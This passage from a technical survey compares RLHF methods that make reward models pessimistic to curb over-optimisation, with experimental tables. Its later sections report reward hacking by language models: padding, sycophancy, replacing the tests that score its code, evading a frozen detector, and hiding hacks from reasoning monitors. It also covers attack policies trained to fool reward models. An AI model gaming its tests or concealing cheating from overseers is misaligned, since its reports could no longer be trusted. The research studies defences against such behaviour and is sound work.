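while the policy maximises the same difference minus a KL penalty. The reference responses are acceptable answers, such as those that people preferred. This is the comparison in the general objective at the start, which PET uses to retrain a whole reward model. In AdvPO, only the final weights can change.

AdvPO can give a good but unusual response little or no penalty. The penalty depends on whether the response differs from the reference responses in the same way as the policy's responses do on average. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the policy has drifted only along the first coordinate. The response (0, 1) then gets no penalty, although it is ten times as uncertain as (1, 0). But if the policy starts to give such answers regularly, its average shifts towards them and the penalty grows.

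The researchers then trained on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it called a tie or gave conflicting verdicts. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summary prompts, with ties making up the rest.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue, win–loss | Summaries, win–loss |
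|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| No uncertainty penalty, but with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| The same uncertainty, subtracted from each response | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Three 7-billion models, variance rule | 29.3%–21.9% | 60%–33% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

The third and fifth rows suggest that too much pessimism lowers quality, especially in summaries. In the second row, AdvPO's advantage over ordinary training shrinks on summaries when both methods use the reference responses, so those responses account for part of the advantage.

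### Penalising only unsupported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, wanted to penalise unfamiliar responses without changing the value of familiar ones. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. For each token the policy writes, the method does one of two things:

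- If the predicted probability is above a tiny threshold, the token counts as supported and training estimates its value in the usual way.
- Otherwise, the method sets its value to the lowest possible level.

Conservative Q-learning penalises rarer actions more heavily, whereas here a token with a predicted probability of 1% counts as supported, just as one with 50% does.

Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable rewards by comparing responses from policy training with the starting model's answers. The reward model agreed with a larger stand-in for human judgement in 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and in 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

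They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Their method kept both the learned and true rewards rising at every size and reached the highest true reward. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. These included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models under the worst-case and variance rules. Their method also stayed reliable at larger KL distances from the starting policy than a KL penalty did, so the policy had more room to improve.

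Dai and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, training reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. A new answer made of supported tokens therefore keeps its full value, even if nobody has combined them before, but the method rules out a good answer that needs even one unsupported token. The reward model was still right more often than wrong about such responses (58.1%), which suggests that the method sometimes discards correct judgements. They also note that a prompt unlike the training data may have no supported response at all.

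The restriction might not stop the list exploit that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since every token in an added list item can be supported. Even among supported responses, the reward model was wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons.

### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured unfamiliarity in a representation that should ignore irrelevant differences. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers s. Training rewards the network for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalises it for keeping anything else. The policy then receives

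r − γ × √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)),

where μ is the average s of the starting model's responses, Σ describes how those responses vary, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a difference relative to the usual spread in that direction. If s normally varies by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 adds a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

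GPT-4 labelled the exploits, based on common patterns such as empty repetition and excessive caution. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the exploits lay far from the starting model's responses, while the policy's normal responses stayed close. This pattern did not appear with an ordinary reward model, which suggests that the compression matters.

An answer in an unusual style may escape the penalty if the compression removes the difference in style. An answer that is unusual in a way that affects preferences remains distant and loses reward, even if it is better than anything the starting model wrote. The test gave little evidence about such answers because the normal responses were close to the old ones. It also relied on known patterns, so it provides less evidence about new kinds of exploit.

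The next table shows how often InfoRM with the distance penalty won and lost against other methods, as judged by GPT-4. All policies started from Llama2-7B.

| Compared with | Helpfulness, win–loss | Harmlessness, win–loss |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2%–24.2% | 39.2%–16.3% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0%–13.0% | 30.0%–24.2% |
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9%–13.6% | 57.2%–10.5% |
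| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5%–16.7% | 51.3%–14.9% |

The distance penalty made little difference to helpfulness but clearly improved harmlessness. Most of the helpfulness advantage over ensembles came from the new reward model, which beat the mean rule by 49.2% to 15.3% even without the penalty. The KL penalty seems to have reduced helpfulness much more than the distance penalty did.

The results also suggest that the best ensemble rule varies between language models. With Llama2-7B, the worst-case ensemble did slightly better than the mean. With Mistral-7B, InfoRM and its distance penalty beat the worst-case ensemble by 61.9% to 14.3% in helpfulness, and the mean by 47.5% to 16.2%. Taking the lowest score rather than the mean therefore seems to have made the Mistral policy less helpful, although Miao and colleagues did not compare the two ensembles directly.

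## PET: training a language model's reward to score its own best responses low

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which Xu and colleagues introduced in May 2025, is a stage between fitting a reward model and training a policy. It finds the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowers their scores, while the human comparisons keep the scores they support from falling. Unlike ensembles and distance penalties, PET doesn't need an estimate of where the reward model is unreliable.

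### One round of PET

PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and have a fixed language model write n responses to each.
2. Keep the response with the highest score for each prompt. This is best-of-n sampling.
3. Have the same language model write one reference response to each prompt, with less randomness.
4. Adjust the reward model slightly, so that the selected responses lose score relative to the reference responses and the model still predicts the human comparisons.

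The fourth step lowers

[mean r on selected responses − mean r on reference responses] + β × [prediction error on human comparisons].

In the main experiments n was 64 and β was 10. Suppose one response keeps being the best of the 64, and 80% of people prefer it to the reference response. An ordinary reward model would predict 80%, a lead of 1.39 points. Under the penalty, the prediction settles lower by 1/β, or 10 percentage points, at 70%, and the lead shrinks to 0.85. If nobody has compared a response with any other, no comparison data directly counteracts the penalty. Its score keeps falling until another response overtakes it, or until training on labelled responses that the network represents similarly stops the fall.

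Xu and colleagues made only one pass through the data, with a learning rate one hundredth of the policy's. The finished reward model predicted the human comparisons about as well as the ordinary one. Many reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well, and PET looks for one whose top-scoring responses have the smallest lead over the reference.

### Why best-of-n sampling removes the inner maximisation

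The general objective is a contest in which the reward model minimises the expression in step 4 and a policy maximises it, with the policy's responses replacing the selected ones. The inner maximisation finds the policy that maximises the expression for a given reward model. Solving the contest directly would mean retraining the policy after every change to the reward, which is slow and often unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore consider only best-of-n policies, each of which draws n responses from the same language model and returns the one that some reward model scores highest.

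Among these policies, the one that selects by r earns the highest mean r. If r gives three responses scores of 1, 4 and 2, selecting by r earns 4, and selecting by any other reward model earns 4 or less. This also holds on average, because the draws have the same distribution whichever reward model is used to select. Step 2 therefore solves the inner maximisation exactly, and only the minimisation over r remains.

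Changing r also changes which responses score highest, but because the selection already maximises r, a small change in the selection has no first-order effect on the mean score. Step 4 can therefore treat the selected responses as fixed text and lower their scores directly.

### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues proved that best-of-n sampling with the finished reward earns nearly as much true reward as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The possible shortfall halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The theorem has two main conditions:

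- The true reward must be one of the functions that the reward model can represent.
- The data must cover the policy used for comparison. This fails if some candidate reward fits the recorded comparisons perfectly but misjudges how much better that policy is than the reference.

The second condition excludes good solutions that are unlike anything in the data, such as C in the three-state example. The proof also requires the finished reward to be the most pessimistic choice against the finished policy. It follows a proof by Liu and colleagues, who state conditions under which this is true, but the theorem for PET doesn't include such conditions.

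The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which can move much further. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model that wrote them. The policy that Xu and colleagues then trained on the pessimistic reward reached 114.

### Results on summaries and film reviews

The main test was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy and the reward model both started from Pythia-1b, a 1-billion-parameter language model. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged each summary against one written by a person. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons. The table gives the win rates after reinforcement learning, with the KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets.

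| Reward | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward left the policy far worse than it started. The pessimistic reward prevented this collapse, so it could replace the KL penalty, but it scored only 0.6 points higher than the penalty did. Using both did worse than using either alone, which suggests that the combination was too pessimistic, though Xu and colleagues report only one strength of KL penalty.

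The result shows that a policy can move far from the data without exploiting the learned reward, since a policy at a KL divergence of 114 wrote summaries as good as those of a policy at 9.2. It does not show that the distant policy found anything better than the data contained, since the judge preferred its summary to the human one in 41% of cases.

Xu and colleagues also used the two rewards for best-of-n sampling, without training a policy:

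| Responses per prompt | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic reward | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The paper's caption attributes these figures to IMDB, a set of film reviews, but its text describes them as summarisation results, and the 32.0% for 64 responses also appears among the summarisation scores. The pessimistic reward did better at every n, but results with the ordinary reward were still improving at 128 responses, so there was no sign that more search was uncovering exploits. PET may instead have corrected a bias that already affected ordinary responses. The later conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward favoured long responses and that PET removed most of this bias.

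In the film-review task, the policy had to write a positive continuation of a review. The classifier that labelled the training comparisons also scored the results, so the true reward was known for this task. PET followed by reinforcement learning scored 98.3, against 95.0 for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

That lead depended on the run. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second random seed, and the next table gives the averages. RPO, Liu and colleagues' method, adds imitation to DPO.

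| Method | Summaries, win rate against people | PET's win rate against the method, summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward with a KL penalty | 40.5% | 57.2% | 92.0 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 51.2% | 95.0 |
| RPO | 33.6% | 62.0% | 93.1 |
| PET, no KL penalty | 41.4% | – | 96.1 |

PET's average of 96.1 on film reviews means that its second run scored about 93.9, below DPO. On summaries, PET's advantage over the KL penalty looks larger when the two are compared directly than when each is compared with human summaries, and DPO nearly tied with PET. The evidence comes from two runs of a very small model, and it supports PET more as an alternative to existing methods than as an improvement on them.

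### RPO: the same pessimism as an imitation term

A year before PET, Liu and colleagues studied almost the same contest between a policy and a reward model. Their version includes a KL penalty on the policy, which lets them eliminate the reward model altogether.

They first show that the order of the minimisation and maximisation doesn't matter under certain conditions. The main one holds, for example, if mixing any two candidate reward functions gives another candidate. The policy's maximisation can then come first, and its solution is the exponential formula for the KL penalty. Reading this formula backwards expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting it into the contest leaves a loss for the policy alone:

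DPO loss + η × τ × [mean of −log π(y) on reference responses],

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, τ is the strength of the KL penalty and η is the strength of the pessimism. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses in the dataset as the reference, so the second term trains the policy to imitate them. The KL strength already present in DPO only changes the size of the update from each comparison, whereas the imitation term also changes its direction.

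The RPO experiments used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. During DPO training, the probability of the responses people had preferred kept falling, and RPO greatly reduced this fall. GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, but with 150 prompts per model, differences that small could easily be chance. On the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 23.3% compared with DPO's 21.2% for the first model, and 15.5% compared with 15.4% for the second.

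RPO did worse than DPO on both of Xu and colleagues' tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward makes a KL penalty unnecessary. Their bound also lacks a term, present in Liu and colleagues' bound, that grows with the comparison policy's KL divergence. But the formula that eliminates the reward model requires the KL penalty. Without the penalty, PET has to train a reward model explicitly, which is why it needs best-of-n sampling.

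### Changing one sign turns pessimism into optimism

In the same month as RPO, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived a similar loss that can be either pessimistic or optimistic. Their method, VPO, starts from the value of a reward function, meaning the best result that any policy can achieve under it:

J(r) = max over π of [mean r − τ × KL].

VPO fits the reward by minimising

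[prediction error on comparisons] − s × α × J(r),

where α sets the strength of the second term. When the data are fixed, s is −1, so fitting favours reward functions under which even the best policy achieves little. When a judge can label new responses, s is +1, and fitting favours reward functions that promise a lot.

Computing J(r) looks hard because it contains a maximisation over policies. Cen and colleagues avoid it in four steps:

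1. The best policy is π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Taking logarithms gives r(y) − τ × log[π(y)/π₀(y)] = τ × log Z. The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt, and its average over prompts is J(r).
3. Because the left-hand side doesn't vary between responses, its average over any fixed set of calibration responses also equals J(r).
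4. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so the designers can set the mean reward of the calibration responses to zero. This leaves J(r) = −τ × [mean of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) on calibration responses].

Suppose τ is 1 and there are two responses, each with a starting probability of 50%. The calibration response has a reward of 0. If the other has a reward of 2, the best policy gives the calibration response a probability of 12%, and J is −log(0.12/0.5), or about 1.43. If the other also has a reward of 0, the calibration response stays at 50% and J is 0. Lowering the value of the reward function is therefore the same as raising the probability of the calibration response.

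Substituting this into the fitting objective gives a loss for the policy:

DPO loss + s × α × τ × [mean of log π(y) on calibration responses].

When s is −1, minimising this loss makes the calibration responses more likely. If these are the preferred responses in the data, the result is essentially RPO. When s is +1, the same term makes them less likely, so the policy tries other responses. This is safe only if someone then judges those responses, because otherwise the positive sign would push the policy towards the overestimated responses that a pessimistic reward is meant to suppress. MURAL's optimism about unseen states also relies on fresh experience.

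Cen and colleagues proved guarantees for both signs when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They tested the pessimistic version on three language models with multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

The optimistic version collects new comparisons as it trains. In a summarisation test, its win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's, and more so with a larger α, but ended higher. Another test trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with a second model judging new responses between rounds. VPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%, compared with 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% for DPO. Optimism may have helped in the first round, but the advantage was gone by the third.

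VPO may offer a way to move from fixed data to new judgements, the step at which pessimistic values caused problems in the Cal-QL experiments. But Cen and colleagues tested the two signs separately, so their results don't show what happens when a policy trained with one sign switches to the other.

### Pessimism about comparisons

A reward model scores each response on its own. Some methods instead use a preference model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) showed that naive pessimism about a preference model can drive a policy towards responses that nobody has judged.

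Their example has three responses. Response 1 certainly beats response 2, and nobody has compared response 3 with either. The policy maximises its chance of beating an opponent, assuming the worst about every unknown comparison. If it always gives response 1, the opponent can give response 3, and in the worst case the policy always loses. If it gives responses 1 and 3 half the time each, it wins at least 25% of the time, because identical responses tie, which counts as half a win. The pessimistic policy therefore gives response 3 half the time, although nobody has compared it with the others.

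Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. Response 1 then wins at least half the time, and the policy always gives it. A pessimistic reward model doesn't have this problem, because it gives unjudged responses low scores.

The practical methods, P3O and PRPO, train a policy against a preference model and a reward model respectively. As the policy trains, both methods also update the model to lower its predicted chance that the policy's responses beat those of an average of the policy's earlier versions. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those it made after fitting the human data. The KL penalty on the policy is almost zero. The language experiments did not use the explicit restriction on the opponent because the starting policy already resembled the data.

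The summarisation policy had 770 million parameters, and a second policy trained to give helpful answers had 8 billion. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results. The table compares the methods with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm used here with an ordinary reward, and with Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Gupta and colleagues tuned the KL penalty for both.

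| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful answers | Helpful answers, judge told to avoid verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPO against REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| PRPO against Nash-EMA | 58% | 24% | 58% |
| P3O against REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| P3O against Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |

Policies trained with REINFORCE learned to format nearly every helpful answer as a list, and those trained with Nash-EMA did so for more than half. Both wrote answers 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, whose formatting stayed much closer to the data. Eisenstein and colleagues had found the same overuse of lists even when they averaged an ensemble of reward models. Lowering the score of whatever the policy does more often doesn't depend on reward models disagreeing, so it can suppress an error that they all share.

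It is less clear whether the lists were an exploit. The judge strongly preferred Nash-EMA's long, list-heavy answers when asked only which answer was more helpful, but its preference reversed when the instructions asked for answers that were "not overly verbose". The instructions for judging summaries also favoured very short ones, which helps methods that avoid padding. Without human judgements, it is impossible to tell from the experiment whether the penalty removed an exploit or a format that users would have liked.

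The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how far the policies drifted. According to the text, REINFORCE stayed closer to the starting policy on summaries than P3O and PRPO did, but a figure caption describes the pessimistic methods as having the lower KL divergence. The paper therefore adds little to PET's evidence that a policy far from its starting point can still be good.

### Tests on larger models and other replacements for the KL penalty

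Xu and colleagues tested PET only on models with 1 billion parameters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a related test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using reward models trained to resist inputs designed to mislead them. On two sets of difficult prompts, a language-model judge preferred policies trained on these reward models to policies trained on an ordinary one, by statistically significant margins. The policies also tended to drift less per token from the starting model, whereas PET's best policy drifted very far. Drift can apparently be small or large when the reward is robust, so KL divergence, which measures drift, is a poor test by itself of whether the reward has improved.

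Other recent work applies pessimism at other points in training. In 2026, Ahmed, Wang and Wang proposed a version of DPO that optimises for the worst reward function within a set determined by the data, and showed that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model can produce the resulting policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and steers the policy towards solutions where small changes to its weights make little difference, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty across the paper's language-model experiments, including mathematics tasks where the policy could otherwise exploit a language-model judge.

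## Adv-RM: penalising only the responses judged to be exploits

For each prompt, PET lowers the score of the reward model's top-rated response, even if that response is good. Designers can spare more good responses by looking for exploits first and penalising only those. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) introduced one such method, Adv-RM. It trains a separate policy to write responses that a reward model overrates, adds them to the preference data as the rejected responses in new comparisons, and retrains the reward model.

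### Searching for exploits

The search uses two reward models, rescaled so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The target is the model that the designers want to repair, and the comparison model provides a second opinion. For each prompt, T is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses. The attacking policy receives a reward of

target score − λ × comparison score, if the target score is above T,

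and a much lower reward otherwise. Bukharin and colleagues set λ to 8, 10 or 12. The attacking policy therefore gains most from a response that the comparison model scores very badly but the target still scores above average.

Disagreement between the reward models alone would be a poor guide to which responses are exploits. With λ at 1, the policy can succeed with a good response that both models score highly, as long as the target model scores it higher. In a test where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, this equal weighting cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold T, no attack succeeded.

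### The selection test

Adv-RM treats a response as an exploit only if it meets two conditions:

- The target scores it above T.
- The difference, target score − λ × comparison score, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting policy's responses.

Suppose λ is 10, T is 0, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.8 on the starting policy's responses. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 9.2, so a response counts as an exploit only if its difference is above 18.

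| Response | Target score | Comparison score | Difference | Counts as an exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | no |
| Mildly disputed | 1 | −0.5 | 6 | no |
| Strongly disputed | 1 | −2.5 | 26 | yes |
| Shared error | 3 | 3 | −27 | no |

An ordinary good response should not be penalised, because it is judged an exploit only if the comparison model ranks it among the worst answers. For a response with a target score of 1, the comparison score would have to be below about −1.7. An ensemble penalty would also lower the reward somewhat for a response on which the models mildly disagree.

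Bukharin and colleagues found evidence that mild disagreement is best ignored. The correlation between disagreement and true reward was −0.05 among the starting policy's responses and −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses, where disagreement was much larger.

The test can still reject a good answer if the comparison model scores it far too low, as might happen with an unusual solution. It also misses any exploit that both models score highly.

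### Turning exploits into comparisons

Each exploit becomes the rejected half of a new pair. The preferred half is a response from the starting policy that the target scores above average for that prompt. Nobody labels these pairs by hand. The researchers added about 1,000 of them to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch with the usual loss,

−log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response).

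The gradient of this loss with respect to the reward gap shrinks toward zero once the model ranks the pair correctly. Its magnitude is 0.88 when the exploit leads by 2 points, but only 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3. The gradient of PET's penalty term, by contrast, has the same magnitude throughout.

The researchers then searched for exploits in the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

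### How often the search succeeded

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three published reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response higher than a normal one but a judge preferred the normal one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and they could call a tie. Two language models also judged responses to 128 prompts, and a preference counted only if it held with the two responses shown in either order.

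For the baseline in the last column, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-trained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
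| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The over-trained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, so labelling all its responses as failures would have produced many false negatives. Adv-RM's labels are better but imperfect, since people did not prefer the normal response in about a fifth of the pairs for the two Nemotron models.

Llama 405B agreed with people far less often about the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may also fool language-model judges, so these judges may be unreliable for checking the labels. The exploits were mostly crude defects. They differed between reward models, and an exploit that worked on one model rarely worked on another.

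The experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward applied a stricter standard, requiring an attack's true reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary responses. On the training prompts, 93% of attacks met this standard with the selection test and 73% without it, so the selection test removed most of the mislabelled responses.

### Longer training before quality falls

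The researchers next trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the repaired reward, using human preference data. A policy trained on an ordinary reward peaked in quality after about 80 steps, while the new policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

The other baselines were the mean of an ensemble, the mean minus the standard deviation, and RRM, which creates extra comparisons using responses to unrelated prompts. RRM was the strongest of these baselines, but training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. When a larger reward model supplied the true reward, Adv-RM raised the policy's peak performance only slightly, and its main benefit was to prevent the later decline.

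Adv-RM did little damage to the reward model's judgement of ordinary responses. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat comparisons and fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on easier ones.

Adding more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse, probably because the exploits were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports a similar limit. Strong adversarial training of the reward model did not significantly improve the policy's judged quality over a medium amount, and that reward model fitted held-out data worse than one with no adversarial training.

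The method also triples the cost of training. Two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for the standard procedure.

### A detector that reduces the reward

Adv-RM repairs the reward model before policy training, so it cannot respond to an exploit that appears later. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARA, a two-stage method that instead leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector to check each response during policy training.

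The first stage trains an attacking policy to earn a high reward while evading the detector. The detector uses the reward model's internal representation of a response to estimate the probability A that the response is genuine. Its genuine examples are responses that people preferred, which the researchers also checked with task-specific measures. Its examples of exploits come from the attacking policy.

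Some of the attacking policy's responses may be good, so ARA filters them with a suspicion score:

(1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the response outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the response scores no higher than the preferred answer. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the response with the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer, both in the reward model's internal representation. It is 1 when the two directions match.

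Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the attacking response 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the suspicion score is 0.2, and the response may just be a better answer of the same kind. If C is 0.1, the score is 1.8. A good answer that improves on the preferred one in a new way would also have a low C, so the filter can wrongly flag it as an exploit.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the detector and train a new policy on

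r × A^γ,

where γ sets the severity. With γ at 2, a response keeps 81% of its reward if A is 0.9 and 4% if A is 0.2. As with Xu and Denil's reward gate, the reward needs to be non-negative.

### Results in three scenarios

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three kinds of exploit:

- **Sycophancy:** the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.
- **Length:** the model pads its responses.
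- **Code gaming:** the model makes the visible tests pass without solving the general problem.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Helpfulness and the share of coding problems solved on held-out tests show whether the defence harmed useful behaviour.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
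| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA suppressed the exploits most and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Its responses were shorter but not worse, as they also overlapped more with the reference summaries than those of any other method. The other two language models in the study showed the same pattern.

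The last two rows separate the effect of the detector from that of the search for exploits. Retraining the reward model on ARA's attacks reduced exploits more than Adv-RM did, and using the detector reduced them further. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results partly to its two reward models sharing biases from the same data, which leads them to give some exploits similar scores.

The filter also helped. Labelling all of the attacking policy's responses as exploits, as VICE does with visited states, raised code gaming from 18.4% to 27.9% and average response length from 157 to 186 tokens.

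A detector trained on one kind of exploit gave some protection against others. Training it only on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming just from 61.3% to 48.2%. Designers therefore need examples that resemble the exploits they expect.

### How much reward good responses lose

At the best settings of γ (2 for sycophancy and length, 3 for code), genuine high-scoring responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. Higher values of γ suppressed more exploits but began to penalise good behaviour too heavily.

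The detector also changes how the reward ranks genuine responses. The rank correlation between their original and reduced rewards was 0.58 for sycophancy, 0.72 for length and 0.75 for code. Some genuine responses therefore fall below others they had outranked, and these changes may be errors or corrections.

The detector's error rates were between 4% and 9% on genuine responses and exploits, but these may be optimistic. Beigi and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.82, which is the probability that the detector scores a random genuine response higher than a random exploit. The error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85 in every scenario, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests.

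When exploits are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag more honest responses than exploits. Before reinforcement learning, 3.8% of the coding responses were exploits. Among 1,000 coding responses, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time would flag about 36 of the 38 exploits, but also about 48 of the 962 honest responses.

The detector is also frozen during policy training, so the policy could learn to evade it. The researchers expect it to keep detecting exploits because they trained it against a policy trained to evade it. ARA needs access to the reward model's internal representation, and it can miss exploits whose representations resemble those of preferred answers.

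### Penalising flagged responses or dropping them

In 2025, researchers measured the harm from detector errors more directly by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. They left a loophole that let the model replace the tests used to score its code. The model almost never did this at first, but after ordinary training it cheated to pass 79% of the time.

The researchers tried two ways of handling a flagged answer. A penalty deducts the 3 points that the answer earned for passing the tests, leaving 0.5 for correct formatting. Screening drops the answer from the training update. They ran each combination of detector and method three times.

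With a perfect detector, the final rate of cheating was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, so removing exploits need not reduce competence if the detector makes no mistakes.

The researchers then flipped some of the perfect detector's labels to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%. At these accuracies, the penalty prevented cheating better than screening did, but it harmed coding performance more. The table shows why by comparing the average reward for an answer that cheats with that for an honest correct answer. An unflagged wrong answer earns 0.5.

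| Detector accuracy | Penalty | Cheating answer | Honest correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

With a 90% accurate detector and a penalty of 3, cheating still earns more reward on average than an honest failure. In one of the three runs with these settings, the policy learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate over the three was 15%. For cheating to earn less than 0.5 on average, the penalty has to exceed 3 divided by the detector's accuracy, which is 3.3 points at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. But a larger penalty also takes more reward from honest answers that the detector flags by mistake.

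Screening drops those answers from training but does not penalise them. But a cheating answer that the detector misses keeps its full reward of 3.5, the same as an honest correct answer. Dropping many answers also leaves a smaller batch, in which each missed exploit has more influence. Across all the detectors, the cheating rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal detector accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with the penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

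A detector's overall accuracy does not determine how well it prevents cheating. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating answers. Penalising the answers it flagged gave some protection, though its many false alarms clearly reduced what the model learned about coding. With screening, two of the three runs ended in cheating. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations was about 80% accurate during training, and penalising the answers it flagged prevented cheating in all three runs. It did better than the artificial detector with 90% accuracy, perhaps because its errors were not random.

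Some models may also have learned to exploit the detector. In runs where cheating took hold, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to establish the cause.

Penalising visible signs of cheating can also teach a model to hide its cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

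## A live music accompanist: a discriminator that restored variety

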